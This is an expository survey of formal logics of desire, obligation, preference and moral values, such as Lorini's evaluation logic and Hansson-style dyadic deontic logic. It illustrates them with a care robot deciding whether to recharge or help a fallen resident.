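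Strongly desiring A does not imply strongly desiring A ∧ B. The robot can strongly desire to recharge without strongly desiring to recharge while the resident lies on the floor, since it may prefer to recharge while she sits in her chair. But if the agent considers it possible that A is false, a strong desire for A implies an ordinary desire for A, which in turn implies an ordinary desire for A ∧ B, for any B. The robot therefore still has an ordinary desire to recharge while she lies on the floor.

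An agent can strongly desire two things only if one of them guarantees the other within its information set. The robot cannot strongly desire both to recharge and to help, because w2 would have to be more desirable than w3 and w3 more desirable than w2. The vehicles at the crossroads meet the condition because a vehicle that loses no time has not collided.

### Exceptions and repulsion

The 2014 paper handles exceptions with conditional desires. In context A, an agent desires B if Δ(A ∧ B) > Δ(A ∧ ¬B). The robot can desire to recharge in general but desire not to recharge when the resident is on the floor. The paper's method assigns no more desirability than these two statements require. It might assign 0.4 to every world where the robot recharges, 0.7 to not recharging while she is on the floor, and 0 to not recharging while she is in her chair. Once the robot learns that she is on the floor,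 it desires not to recharge.

This verdict is right, but the most desirable world is now one in which the resident is lying on the floor. The degrees make sense for comparing the robot's options within a situation but would be a poor guide for a robot that could influence which situation arises. The inference to A ∧ B also still holds, since recharging while she lies there still has degree 0.4.

*Hidden Uncertainty in the Logical Representation of Desires* (Lang et al., 2003) ranks worlds by normality as well as by preference, and interprets conditional desires in terms of the most normal worlds. An agent can then desire wine without desiring corked wine, provided that corked bottles are abnormal.

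In Lorini's 2021 logic, a "conditional desire" is instead what an agent would desire if it came to desire something else. For example, if the robot that desires only to recharge also came to desire helping, the least desirable world would be w4, where it neither recharges nor helps, so it would still desire to recharge.

We can treat the case of the resident on the floor more directly by separating attraction from repulsion, as de Lima, Lorini and colleagues (2024) do in *A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes (extended version)*. Suppose the robot believes that recharging brings it a reward and that having the resident on the floor brings it a punishment. Every world where it recharges while she lies there is then both attractive and repulsive, and the robot is "ambivalent" about that combination. It is "motivated" by recharging while she is in her chair, which is attractive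 and not always repulsive, and the logic implies that it prefers this to the ambivalent case. The logic does not yet include strengths of attraction and repulsion, so it cannot express that the repulsion outweighs the attraction. It also defines desires in terms of beliefs about reward and punishment, whereas David Hume, whose view Lorini's hedonic account draws on, held that desires are not a kind of belief.

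### Optimistic, pessimistic and realistic preference

An agent often has to compare two statements, A and B, that are each true in several worlds. Lorini's 2021 logic includes two ways to do this. An optimistic agent compares the best world where A is true with the best world where B is true, and a pessimistic agent compares the worst of each. Suppose a robot wants to reach its charger as soon as possible. The corridor always takes two minutes. The lift takes one minute if it works and ten if it gets stuck. An optimistic robot prefers the lift (one minute against two), and a pessimistic robot prefers the corridor (two minutes against ten).

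Ordinary desire is a pessimistic preference. If there is a least desirable world, an agent desires A exactly when the worst world in which A is true is better than the worst world in which A is false.

Both comparisons cover every world in the information set, however implausible. *Realistic* preference compares only the most plausible worlds, which determine the agent's beliefs. If the robot believes that the lift is working, it realistically prefers the lift, whether it is an optimist or a pessimist. Realistic preference ignores implausible outcomes, even catastrophic ones, whereas a decision theorist who uses probabilities would give them some weight.

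### How desires change

Agents sometimes have to revise their desires even when they learn nothing new about the world. As Dubois and colleagues point out, adding a new desire to the old ones may leave the agent desiring everything. Lorini's logic has two kinds of revision. *Radical* revision with A moves every world where A is true above every world where A is false, and otherwise keeps the old order. *Conservative* revision with A moves only the least desirable of the worlds where A is false to the bottom. The table shows what happens when the care robot, which so far desires only to recharge, revises its desires with "the robot helps".

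| | Order of the worlds, most desirable first | Resulting desires |
|---|---|---|
| Before | w2 (recharges), then w3 (helps) and w4 (neither) tied | Strongly desires to recharge |
| After conservative revision | w2, w3, w4 | Strongly desires to recharge, also desires to help |
| After radical revision | w3, w2, w4 | Strongly desires to help, also desires to recharge |

Radical and conservative revision give different results in the crossroads example. Suppose one vehicle learns that the other is an ambulance carrying a patient. After radical revision with "the ambulance loses no time", the vehicle strongly desires that the ambulance lose no time, and its desire not to lose time itself becomes an ordinary one. Conservative revision would change nothing, because the worst world in which the ambulance loses time is the collision, which the vehicle already ranks lowest. It would still prefer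 to go first.

The numerical theory also has a rule for revising desires, which can remove unrelated ones. Suppose a robot desires to recharge with strength 0.8 and to tidy the room with strength 0.3, and then acquires a desire of strength 1 not to recharge. The rule removes every old desire that is no stronger than the conflict, which here has strength 0.8, so the robot also loses its desire to tidy. If the desire to recharge had strength 0.3 and the desire to tidy had strength 0.8, the robot would keep its desire to tidy.

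In the framework of de Lima and colleagues, desires change when beliefs change. In their example, a boy named Bob would rather not tidy his room because he thinks tidying is tiring. His mother can threaten to ban television, promise him crêpes, or tell him that the job will not necessarily tire him. Any two of these are enough to reverse his preference.

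## Ideal worlds, obligation and betterness

The care robot's desires depend on which worlds attract it, but whether it ought to help the resident depends on ideality, which is how well each world meets moral standards. The first possible-worlds theories of obligation treated ideality as a yes-or-no property. Many later ones treat it as a matter of degree, because agents sometimes break their duties and what they do next still matters.

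### How "ought" became a box

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces its guiding analogy, between the obligatory and the necessary, to tenth-century Islamic thought. Something is permitted if its negation is not obligatory, just as something is possible if its negation is not necessary. Georg Henrik von Wright made deontic logic a full branch of symbolic logic in 1951. Føllesdal and Hilpinen (1971) describe how the standard theory came to count as obligatory whatever is true in all "deontically ideal" alternatives.

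That theory, standard deontic logic, is the KD system from the first section with the box written as O, for "it ought to be that". The formula OA is true at a world if and only if A is true at every world acceptable from it. By K, we can infer OB from O(A → B) and OA. D rules out conflicting obligations, and the rule of necessitation makes every theorem obligatory.

Suppose the only acceptable world under the care home's rules is w3, where the robot helps and does not recharge. Then O*h* and O¬*c* are true at w2, w3 and w4, so the robot ought to help and must not recharge now. If it goes to the charger anyway, the actual world is w2, and the logic represents the broken duty by making O*h* true and *h* false there.

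Some philosophers doubted that a logic of norms was possible, because a command is neither true nor false. A common reply is that O*h* is a statement about what some body of norms requires, not a command, so it can be true or false.

Stig Kanger and Alan Ross Anderson independently derived the same logic in another way. Kanger added a constant *d*, "all normative demands are met", to ordinary modal logic and defined OA as □(*d* → A). This may be circular as an analysis of obligation, since a normative demand seems to be just an obligation. But the definition shows how coarse the theory is. It distinguishes worlds only by whether they meet every demand, so a world that violates one minor rule counts the same as a world that violates them all.

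### Ross's paradox

In 1941 Alf Ross pointed out that an obligation to mail a letter seems to imply an obligation to mail it or burn it. For the care robot, the derivation runs as follows:

1. O*h* (premise)
2. *h* → (*h* ∨ *c*) (theorem of propositional logic)
3. O(*h* → (*h* ∨ *c*)) (from 2, by necessitation)
4. O*h* → O(*h* ∨ *c*) (from 3, by K)
5. O(*h* ∨ *c*) (from 1 and 4)

A robot that recharges while the resident lies on the floor fulfils the obligation in line 5. The problem comes from lines 2 to 4, by which anything that follows logically from an obligation is also obligatory. The tea drinker's desire for tea or bleach resulted from the same feature of the box, which also causes a problem with conjunctions. If it ought to be that the resident has fallen and the robot helps her, then it ought to be that she has fallen. Arthur Prior raised this second problem in 1958 with the case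 of a Good Samaritan who helps a robbery victim.

Defenders of the inference say that line 5 is merely weak, and that it sounds wrong because nobody who knew the letter had to be mailed would say only that it had to be mailed or burned. They can add that O*h* and O¬*c* remain in force, so a robot that recharges still violates them and cannot use line 5 as an excuse. This is a good reply if the robot consults all its obligations together, but a program that scored the robot by counting fulfilled obligations would give it credit for recharging.

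A designer can also give up the inference by using neighbourhood semantics. The model then lists the propositions that are obligatory at each world, and only logically equivalent formulas must have the same status. The drawback is that the robot could be obliged to both help the resident and call her daughter without being obliged to help the resident.

### After a duty is broken

A contrary-to-duty obligation applies when someone has violated another obligation. For example, a person who has broken a promise ought to apologise. Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that standard deontic logic cannot express such obligations properly. In his example, a man ought to go and help his neighbours, and ought to tell them he is coming if he goes. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.

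The care robot can be in the same position. Let *n* stand for "the robot calls the nurse", and suppose the nurse should stay free for other residents if the robot can manage alone.

1. The robot ought to help: O*h*
2. It ought to be that if the robot helps, it does not call the nurse: O(*h* → ¬*n*)
3. If the robot does not help, it ought to call the nurse: ¬*h* → O*n*
4. The robot does not help: ¬*h*

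These four sentences are consistent, and none follows from the others. But lines 1 and 2 give O¬*n* by K, lines 3 and 4 give O*n* by modus ponens, and D rules out having both.

Rewriting the conditionals does not solve the problem. If line 2 becomes *h* → O¬*n*, it follows from line 4, because a material conditional with a false antecedent is true. If line 3 becomes O(¬*h* → *n*), it follows from line 1, but so does O(¬*h* → the robot locks the resident in). The robot helps in every acceptable world, so any conditional that begins "if the robot does not help" is trivially true in all of them. The worlds where it does not help are all unacceptable, and the logic does not distinguish between unacceptable worlds, so once the robot has failed to help, calling the nurse is no better in the model than doing nothing.

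The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains that giving up D does not solve the problem either. O*n* and O¬*n* would still conflict, and K and necessitation would then make everything obligatory. The logic would also imply that someone who breaks a promise ought both to keep it and to apologise for breaking it, which is called the "pragmatic oddity".

James Forrester's gentle murder case (1984) is more extreme. Under a certain legal system, Smith ought not to murder Jones, but if he does, he ought to do it gently. Suppose that he does. By modus ponens, he ought to murder Jones gently. Murdering gently entails murdering, so by the inference behind Ross's paradox, Smith ought to murder Jones.

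One could again reject that inference, but the earlier step, which logicians call factual detachment, is also suspect. This rule lets one infer "it ought to be that B" from A and "if A, it ought to be that B". It is hard to accept that Smith acquires a duty to kill gently just because he is going to kill, when he could still refrain. Deontic detachment starts from "it ought to be that A" instead of from A. In the care robot's case, deontic detachment produced O¬*n* and factual detachment produced O*n*, so a logic that allows both without restriction will run into such conflicts.

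### Ideal and sub-ideal versions of a world

Andrew Jones and Ingmar Pörn proposed a modest repair in 1985. They kept the division into two classes but gave the worlds that fall short an operator of their own. Each world has ideal versions and sub-ideal versions. One box, here written □ᵢ, means truth in all the ideal versions, and another, □ₛ, means truth in all the sub-ideal ones. Something ought to be the case if it is true in every ideal version and false in at least one sub-ideal version:

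Ought A = □ᵢA ∧ ¬□ₛA

Suppose w3 is the only ideal version of the care robot's situation, and w2 and w4 are the sub-ideal ones. Then the robot ought to help, because it helps in w3 but not in w2 or w4. Logical truths are not obligatory here, because they are also true in the sub-ideal worlds. In standard deontic logic, every logical truth is obligatory, so "nothing is obligatory" is a contradiction, even for a universe without agents.

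Ross's paradox only partly disappears. "The robot helps or recharges" is still obligatory, because it is true in w3 and false in w4. If the robot were certain to do one or the other, w4 would be excluded and the disjunction would no longer be obligatory.

A designer can use the two boxes together to write rules that hold in both ideal and sub-ideal versions, and so remain in force after a violation. But the sub-ideal versions still form a single class. A world where the robot abandons the resident but calls the nurse is sub-ideal, and so is one where it abandons her and calls nobody, so the designer needs a ranking to say that the first is better.

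### The best of the remaining worlds

Bengt Hansson, in 1969, and David Lewis, in the 1970s, based conditional obligation on such a ranking. Their operator O(B | A) means "if A, it ought to be that B":

*O(B | A) is true if and only if B is true in all the best worlds where A is true.*

An unconditional obligation OB is the special case where A is a logical truth, so that B has to be true in all the best worlds overall. Parent (2021), in *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic*, illustrates the approach with a four-world model of Chisholm's example. Adapted to the care robot, it looks like this:

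| Rank | Does the robot help? | Does it call the nurse? |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Yes | No |
| Second | Yes | Yes |
| Third | No | Yes |
| Worst | No | No |

O*h* is true, because the robot helps in the best world. O(¬*n* | *h*) is true, because in the best world where it helps, it does not call the nurse. O(*n* | ¬*h*) is true, because in the best world where it does not help, which is the third, it calls the nurse. If the robot does not in fact help, all four original sentences are true together.

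The contradiction no longer arises because factual detachment fails. O*n* does not follow from O(*n* | ¬*h*) and ¬*h*, since the robot does not call the nurse in the best world overall. Conditional obligations also need not hold under more specific conditions. The robot ought not to call the nurse, other things being equal, but this does not hold on the condition that it fails to help.

A robot that has failed to help needs to know whether to call the nurse now, but the logic provides only a conditional obligation. Many supporters of the approach therefore allow factual detachment when the condition is settled, meaning that nobody can change it any more. If the robot's lifting arm has broken, it is settled that the robot will not help, and O*n* follows. But the worlds where it helps are then no longer possible, so O*h* no longer holds, even if the arm broke because the robot had ignored its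 maintenance schedule.

José Carmo and Andrew Jones (2002) wanted to keep both obligations. They distinguished what is fixed given an agent's decisions from what is fixed whatever the agent decides. Suppose the robot could still help but has decided to stay at the charger. On their account, it has an *actual* obligation to call the nurse and an *ideal* obligation to help without calling her. The two do not contradict each other because they involve different operators. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" does not seem to have two meanings here, and that it is unclear which obligation should guide action, since the robot cannot fulfil both. If a designer let the actual obligation guide the robot and used the ideal one to record the violation, the robot could replace its duty to help with a duty to call the nurse just by deciding not to help.

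### Difficulties with "best"

The definition of conditional obligation assumes that there are best worlds, but there may be none. One of the designers in the first section ranked both w2 (the robot only recharges) and w3 (it only helps) above w4 (it does neither), but left w2 and w3 incomparable. Parent distinguishes two meanings of "best". An *optimal* world is at least as good as every other, while a *maximal* world is one that no other world surpasses. No world is optimal on this designer's ranking, so every statement is true in all of the optimal worlds, and the robot is obliged to do everything, including contradictory things. But w2 and w3 are both maximal, so if "best" means maximal, the robot only has to either recharge or help.

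The maximal reading is the safer one for a ranking with gaps. Under this reading, though, gaps in the ranking can make an agent's other obligations change when it does something permitted, even though one would expect them to stay the same.

Even a ranking without gaps may have no best world, if for every world there is a better one. Lewis objected to assuming that this never happens. One can avoid the assumption by requiring, roughly, that B be true in all A-worlds at or above some level of goodness. Some moral philosophers and economists question whether betterness is transitive, and Parent published a study of weaker conditions than transitivity in 2024.

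A moral objection is that basing duty on the best worlds may make it too demanding. Suppose the robot could help the resident and then sit with her until she felt calm. If that is better than just helping, it happens in all the best worlds, so the theory makes it a duty. The logic then cannot represent acts beyond the call of duty. Paul McNamara and Edwin Mares replied by separating what one must do from what one ought to do, and by giving a formal account of "the least one can do". People often distinguish "must" from "ought", as when they tell a colleague that she can skip a meeting but ought to attend.

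Moral conflicts are another problem. Suppose two residents have fallen, the robot can reach only one, and the two rescues are equally good. All the best worlds then contain a rescue, so the robot's only duty is to rescue one or the other, and it owes nothing further to the resident it leaves. The usual reply is that the ranking represents obligations all things considered. For example, someone who breaks a lunch appointment to rush a choking child to hospital had an obligation to keep the appointment, but it was overridden. This seems right about the lunch, but the ranking by itself doesn't represent the overridden duty.

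Van der Torre and Tan address part of the problem by dividing the reasoning into two phases, each with its own obligation operator. The agent first combines its obligations and only then weakens them. If it has obligations to do A and not to do A, deriving an arbitrary obligation B requires weakening the first to "A or B" and then combining the result with the second. The order of the phases prevents this, so a conflict no longer makes everything obligatory.

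Other logicians do not rank worlds. In input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, a set of conditional norms takes facts as input and produces obligations as output. Factual detachment is the basic operation, and the logic can treat different kinds of permission separately. A theory of the robot's reasoning would also need logics of knowledge and agency, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is far from obvious how to combine these with input/output logic.

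### Rankings built from criteria

A ranking of worlds does not come with reasons. If somebody asks why the robot's third world is better than its fourth, the model contains only the fact that it is. Johan van Benthem and Fenrong Liu add the reasons as a second layer, as van Benthem and Liu, in *Deontic Logic and Preference Change*, set out. The designer lists criteria in order of priority, and the first criterion on which two worlds differ decides which is better. Three criteria produce the care robot's ranking:

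1. The robot helps.
2. If the robot does not help, it calls the nurse.
3. If the robot helps, it does not call the nurse.

The first criterion puts the two worlds where the agent helps above the two where it does not. The second ranks the two worlds where it does not help, and the third ranks the two where it does. Van Benthem and Liu treat the gentle murder the same way, with "no murder" as the first criterion and "if murder, then gently" as the second. Worlds without murder come first, then those with gentle murders, then those with violent ones, so the law still applies to someone who has already broken part of it.

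A priority graph ranks some criteria above others and can leave some unranked relative to each other. World A is at least as good as world B if, for every criterion that only B meets, A meets some higher-priority criterion that B fails. Every reflexive and transitive ranking of worlds can come from such a graph. A designer can therefore always find criteria that fit a robot's ranking after the fact, so a list of criteria does not prove that anyone used them to decide.

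Both new information and new norms can change what the robot ought to do. If it learns that its arm is broken, it rules out the worlds where it helps, and the best remaining world is one where it calls the nurse. Some critics complain that conditional obligations do not carry over to more specific conditions. Van Benthem and Liu reply that obligations should behave this way, because learning more can change which worlds are best.

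A new norm reorders the worlds without adding or removing any. A strong command to do A ranks every world with A above every world without A, as in Lorini's radical revision of desires. A suggestion to do A only cancels any existing preference for worlds without A over worlds with A. In the graph of criteria, the command adds A at the top, and the suggestion adds A alongside the existing criteria.

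Repealing a norm, by contrast, requires more information than the ranking of worlds contains. Suppose one care home's first rule is "help" and its second is "help or call the nurse", while another home has the same rules in reverse order. Under both lists, the best worlds are those where the robot helps, followed by those where it only calls the nurse, then those where it does neither. If each home repeals its first rule, robots in the first home need only help or call the nurse, but robots in the second must still help. A robot whose rules may change therefore needs to store the rules as well as the ranking.

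### Whose ideals?

The formula O*h* ranks worlds by one impersonal standard, without mentioning an agent whose standard it is. The standard might be the care home's rules, the law or morality itself. Chisholm and Alexius Meinong thought this formula could still express personal duties, because the robot ought to do something exactly when it ought to be the case that the robot does it. (Stit logic, the logic of "seeing to it that", provides a rival account of obligations to act.) Christen Krogh and Henning Herrestad instead made the "ought" itself relative to a person.

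Each agent can also have its own ranking. Van Benthem and Liu note that betterness may reflect the preferences of a lawgiver or moral authority. In what they call the "happy Kantian case", where an agent's duties coincide with its inclinations, betterness is the agent's own preference.

Osherson and Weinstein (2014), in *Deontic modality based on preference*, define obligation from the preferences of a single agent. Each world has a utility for that agent, and A is obligatory if the world most like the actual one where A is true has a higher utility than the most similar world where A is false. B is obligatory given A if "A and B" is better than "A and not B". Chisholm's four sentences are consistent on this definition, and Ross's inference fails. Suppose the robot is doing nothing while the resident lies on the floor, and by its own preferences recharging would be no better. It ought to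 help, because helping would be better than doing nothing. But it may have no obligation to help or recharge, because the most similar world where it does either may be one where it recharges.

A weakness of this definition is that it allows obligations to have irrelevant conditions. Saving a rainforest is better than not saving it, whether or not one's shoelaces are tied, so tying one's shoelaces carries an obligation to save a rainforest. Hansson's definition has a similar problem, since the best worlds where someone's shoelaces are tied are presumably worlds where the rainforest survives. Osherson and Weinstein answer that their logic is not meant to track what gives rise to an obligation, and that in a given application all the concepts may be relevant to each other. That answer is reasonable for a logic of consistency, but it would be a poor defence of a robot that treated every true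 conditional as an instruction triggered by its condition.

Relative ideals let the logic describe moral disagreement. If the robot ranks helping above waiting for a doctor and the nurse ranks them the other way round, O*h* can be true for the robot and O¬*h* for the nurse, because D forbids only conflicts within one agent's ideals. Relative ideals also make behaviour easier to explain, because the robot's own ranking can influence its choice, whereas the care home's rules may require it to help without affecting what it does.

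If each agent's obligations depend on its own ranking, there is no common standard for criticizing them. A robot that ranks worlds where residents are abandoned highest ought, relative to that ranking, to abandon them. A designer can partly restore a common standard by also including the care home's ranking in the model. The designer can then precisely describe a robot with the wrong values as one that ought to help by the home's standard but not by its own. The logic does not settle which standard has authority over the robot, so people have to argue for that separately.

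An agent's own ranking may also mix morality with taste. Osherson and Weinstein's utilities express value "all things considered", so if the robot liked recharging enough, recharging would become its duty. Lorini avoids this by giving each agent a moral ranking that is computed from a set of values and kept separate from its desires.

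## Deriving preferences from moral values

In *A Logic of Evaluation*, Lorini uses a list of an agent's moral values to compute which worlds the agent prefers, which worlds are ideal and what the agent can rationally choose. Desires play no part in this logic. The values give reasons for the preferences, as the lists of criteria in the previous section did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) traces the idea of reason-based preference to a distinction von Wright drew in 1963. In his example, someone prefers claret to hock because claret is better for her health, and not just because she likes the taste.

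### A list of sets of worlds

A box operator would give an agent too many values, just as it produced too many desires and obligations. Neighbourhood semantics replaces the box's single set of accessible worlds with a list of sets. The agent values a statement if and only if the exact set of worlds where it is true is on the list. Adding one set to the list does not add any others.

| Formula | In words | When it is true at a world w |
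|---|---|---|
| KA | The agent knows that A | A is true in every world of the agent's information set |
| VA | The agent values A | The set of worlds in the information set where A is true is on the agent's list |
| [⪯]A | A holds in all worlds at least as good as this one | A is true in every world that the agent ranks at least as high as w |

The logic also has a special statement, *id*, which means "this world is ideal for the agent". K and [⪯] follow the usual laws for knowledge and betterness. V is much weaker, and its only closure rule is that an agent who values A, and knows that A and B are true in the same worlds, also values B.

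Even under this rule, a care robot that values helping also values helping without recharging. The only world in its information set where it helps is w3, and it does not recharge there, so both descriptions pick out the same set, {w3}, which is on its list. Lorini accepts such results because the logic describes an ideal reasoner with unlimited resources, who would see the connection at once. The robot does not value leaving its battery uncharged, however, because {w3, w4}, the set of worlds where it does not recharge, is not on the list. Similarly, a patient who values having a tooth filled, and knows that fillings always hurt, values a painful filling but need not value pain.

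Each agent has its own list. Lorini considers this compatible with an objective morality, because two agents may share their ultimate principles and still differ in what they know. In the example, Ann and Bob both deplore unfair acts, but Ann is a utilitarian and Bob a follower of John Rawls, so they value different policies. The example fits the logic badly, because K covers only true information, and more information about the facts would hardly settle the dispute between utilitarians and Rawlsians.

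### From values to a ranking

A world satisfies a value if it belongs to the corresponding set. Two constraints then determine the ranking and the ideal worlds:

- *Within an information set, v is at least as good as w if and only if v satisfies every value that w satisfies.*
- *A world is ideal for an agent if and only if it satisfies all of the agent's values.*

The first constraint is the rule for priority graphs in the case where no criterion has priority over another. Two worlds are equally good if they satisfy the same values, and incomparable if each satisfies a value that the other does not. Lorini also requires an agent to have the same values in every world of its information set, so agents always know their own values.

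Lorini gives three examples of inferences that values should not support. In the first, Mary is planning a party. She values inviting Ann and values inviting Bob, since leaving out either friend would be unfair. But Ann and Bob have just separated, and having both there would embarrass everyone, so Mary does not value inviting both. Values are not closed under conjunction, because VA and VB can be true while V(A ∧ B) is false.

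The formulas describe Mary's values correctly, but the ranking is wrong. A party with both guests satisfies both of her values, so it is ideal, and the logic recommends it. Suppose Mary adds a third value, that the two not meet. Inviting both satisfies the first and second values, inviting only Ann the first and third, and inviting only Bob the second and third. No option satisfies all the values that another does, so all three are among the best, and Mary may still invite both. Dropping closure under conjunction changes what she values, but her values still add up in the ranking.

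The second example is about disjunction. A doctor in intensive care values saving one patient and values saving another, but does not value merely saving one or the other. This is true even if the doctor knows there is only one ventilator. If a second ventilator arrives, the doctor prefers the worlds where both patients live, whereas a colleague who valued only the disjunction would be indifferent between saving one and saving both. The list of values also shows that the doctor still values saving the patient who had to go without a ventilator, which a ranking of worlds alone does not show.

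In the third example, Mary thinks that children should return to school during the covid-19 pandemic with masks and social distancing, but it does not follow that she values their return as such. The ranking matches the formulas here, since a return without precautions satisfies none of her values and is no better than keeping the schools closed. This failure of "weakening" also blocks the counterpart of Ross's paradox, so a robot that values helping need not value "helping or recharging".

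### Unrealistic and conflicting values

Lorini asks whether a rational agent can be a fervent pacifist while knowing that human conflict is unavoidable. One version of the logic allows this, while another rules it out by adding *value realism*, the condition that every value is true in at least one world of the information set (KA → ¬V¬A).

The more permissive version relies on the idea that agents filter out utopian values before forming preferences. The ranking does this automatically, because no world satisfies a utopian value and so no world ranks higher because of it. But such a value also leaves the agent without any ideal world. Worse, the agent then values every statement it knows to be false, because all such statements correspond to the same set, the empty set. A pacifist who values an end to war but knows it is impossible therefore also values any atrocity that the pacifist knows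 did not happen.

Value realism removes this problem along with the utopian values. A designer who wants to keep those values could store them as statements instead of sets of worlds. *From Explicit Allowances to Defeasible Deontic Operators* (Ciabattoni, Dik and colleagues, 2025) does this for permissions. Its ranking also compares worlds by which items on a list they satisfy, but the items are formulas, and the list can include one formula without including another that is logically equivalent.

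A stronger condition, *value consistency*, requires at least one world in the information set to satisfy all the values together. The care robot's values would be realistic but inconsistent if it valued both helping and recharging, since it can do either but not both.

### Choosing among the best worlds

An agent's best worlds are the maximal ones, those that no other world in the information set surpasses. Lorini sorts them into groups that satisfy exactly the same values, and each group is a *candidate choice*. The operator C, for "the agent can rationally choose that", has this definition, where K̂ means "the agent considers it possible that":

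CA = K̂(A ∧ [⪯]A)

CA is true when the agent considers possible some world where A is true, and A is also true in every world at least as good. Lorini's Proposition 4.3 shows that this is equivalent to A being true throughout at least one candidate choice. The equivalence requires that best worlds exist, which a finite list of values guarantees. With infinitely many values, worlds could keep getting better without end, so CA could be true even if there were no candidate choice.

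If the agent's values are consistent, the ideal worlds form the only candidate choice, and CA means that the agent rationally chooses A. Without consistency, CA and C¬A can both be true.

Lorini applies the operator to two mobile robots that collect objects in a room. An obstacle blocks the way to their charging station, and each robot can clear it or leave the work to the other. Let *r*₁ stand for "robot 1 clears the obstacle", *c*₁ for "robot 1 charges its battery" and *e*₁ for "robot 1 is a victim of exploitation", and likewise for robot 2. There are five assumptions:

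1. Each robot values charging its own battery and not exploiting the other: V₁*c*₁, V₁¬*e*₂, V₂*c*₂ and V₂¬*e*₁.
2. Each robot knows that any world where it charges without exploiting the other is ideal for it.
3. Each knows that charging requires a clear path, and that the path is clear only if at least one robot clears it.
4. Each knows that if only one robot clears the obstacle, the other exploits it.
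5. Each robot's values are consistent.

(The paper's formula attributes the last value in the first assumption to robot 1. This must be a misprint, because robot 2's values would then not require it to clear anything.)

The table shows the possibilities from robot 1's point of view, assuming it charges whenever it can and exploitation happens only in the way just described.

| Who clears the obstacle | Does robot 1 charge? | Does robot 1 exploit robot 2? | Which of robot 1's values are satisfied? |
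|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Yes | No | Both |
| Only robot 1 | Yes | No | Both |
| Only robot 2 | Yes | Yes | Charging |
| Neither | No | No | Not exploiting |

The general proof does not depend on the table. For robot 1, it runs as follows:

1. By value consistency, robot 1's information set contains an ideal world. Take any such world.
2. An ideal world satisfies all of robot 1's values, so *c*₁ and ¬*e*₂ are true there.
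3. Since robot 1 charges, the path is clear, so at least one robot has cleared it: *r*₁ ∨ *r*₂.
4. If robot 1 had not cleared it, robot 2 would have done so alone and *e*₂ would be true, which contradicts step 2. So *r*₁ is true in every ideal world.
5. Every world at least as good as an ideal world is also ideal. Robot 1 therefore clears the obstacle in all of them, which gives C₁*r*₁.
6. For C₁¬*r*₁ to be true, there would have to be a world where robot 1 does not clear the obstacle and does not clear it in any world at least as good. But the ideal worlds are at least as good as every other world in the set, and it clears the obstacle in them. So C₁¬*r*₁ is false.

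The same argument works for robot 2. Each robot can therefore rationally choose to clear the obstacle and cannot rationally choose to leave it. If both robots know the assumptions about values and facts, each also knows that this holds for the other.

The proof does not use the second assumption, which rules out further values. It relies mostly on value consistency. If robot 1 knows that its arm is broken, the first two rows of the table no longer apply, and the remaining two satisfy different values. Robot 1 can then rationally choose either to charge its battery to robot 2's detriment or to spare robot 2 and let its own battery run down.

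In this variant, C₁*r*₂ is also true, so robot 1 "can rationally choose" that robot 2 clears the obstacle. The operator applies to states of affairs worth aiming at, whether or not the agent controls them. Lorini planned to compare it with choice in stit logic, where an agent's choices are a primitive part of the model.

### What the axioms leave open

Seven axioms connect knowledge, values, preferences and ideal worlds, and two optional ones express realism and consistency.

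| Axiom | In words |
|---|---|
| KA → [⪯]A | The agent compares only worlds in its information set |
| K(A ↔ B) → (VA → VB) | Statements that the agent knows to be equivalent have the same value |
| VA → KVA | The agent knows its values |
| (VA ∧ A) → [⪯]A | If this world satisfies a value, so does every world at least as good |
| (VA ∧ *id*) → A | Ideal worlds satisfy all values |
| [⪯]A → K(*id* → A) | Ideal worlds are at least as good as this one |
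| *id* → [⪯]*id* | Worlds at least as good as an ideal world are ideal |
| KA → ¬V¬A (optional) | Value realism |
| K̂*id* (optional) | Value consistency |

Lorini proved that the axioms are sound and complete, with or without the optional ones, so a formula is provable if and only if it is true in every model of the corresponding kind. An engineer can therefore rely on derivations in the system, as in the example of the two robots, without checking models one by one.

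The proof uses a weaker kind of model, in which a better world must still satisfy all the values of a worse one, but the agent may also rank worlds that its values do not distinguish. Lorini showed that no formula of the language distinguishes these models from the original ones. Suppose helping is the only value of a care robot that a formula can express. The robot may still prefer recharging to doing nothing, because the original models can contain a value that no formula expresses. The formulas can guarantee that the robot's preferences respect its stated values, but not that they come from those values alone. An auditor who wants the second guarantee would do better to inspect the list of values and the program that computes the ranking from it.

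Lorini left open how hard it is to decide whether a formula is satisfiable, meaning true somewhere in some model. He conjectured that the problem is EXPTIME-complete, meaning that it is solvable in exponential time and at least as hard as every other problem solvable in exponential time. He expected a standard technique to prove that the problem is solvable at all, but that technique would give only a weaker upper bound. He cites a theorem by Edith Hemaspaandra for the lower bound, which concerns adding a universal operator to a logic with several independent modalities. However, each agent's K operator covers only that agent's ranking, so the lower bound may also need a further argument.

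*A Proof Calculus for Ethical Reasoning* (Gao, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) shows that the single-agent version is decidable. Its procedure searches systematically for a proof and produces a finite countermodel if the search fails. For a designer, the countermodel would be a specific situation in which the robot's formulas are true and the expected verdict is false. The conjecture about complexity may still be open, since dblp's bibliography page *Emiliano Lorini*, which runs to about the middle of 2025, lists no title that mentions a solution. Ciabattoni and colleagues obtained a PSPACE result for their logic, which means that reasoning in it needs only a moderate amount of memory. But their language has no operators for knowledge or values, so the result does not transfer directly.

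### Adding a value

Agents can also acquire values. The formula [+A]B means that B is true after the agent has added A to its values. In the full logic, a whole group of agents can add the value at once, and the change is public, so everyone knows about it. Value expansion does three things to the model:

1. It puts the set of A-worlds in the agent's information set on the agent's list.
2. It cancels every judgement that a world without A is at least as good as a world with A.
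3. It restricts the ideal worlds to those where A is true.

The second step is the operation that van Benthem and Liu call a suggestion. They apply it directly to preferences, whereas in Lorini's logic the preferences change because the values have changed.

Suppose the care robot at first values only helping, and its designers then add recharging.

| | Values satisfied | Ranking | What the robot can rationally choose |
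|---|---|---|---|
| Before | w3: helping; w2 and w4: none | w3 is best; w2 and w4 tie | To help |
| After | w2: recharging; w3: helping; w4: none | w2 and w3 are incomparable, and both are above w4 | To help, or to recharge |

Before the change, the robot had to help. The new value breaks the tie between recharging and doing nothing, but it also makes leaving the resident on the floor a rational choice, and no ideal world remains.

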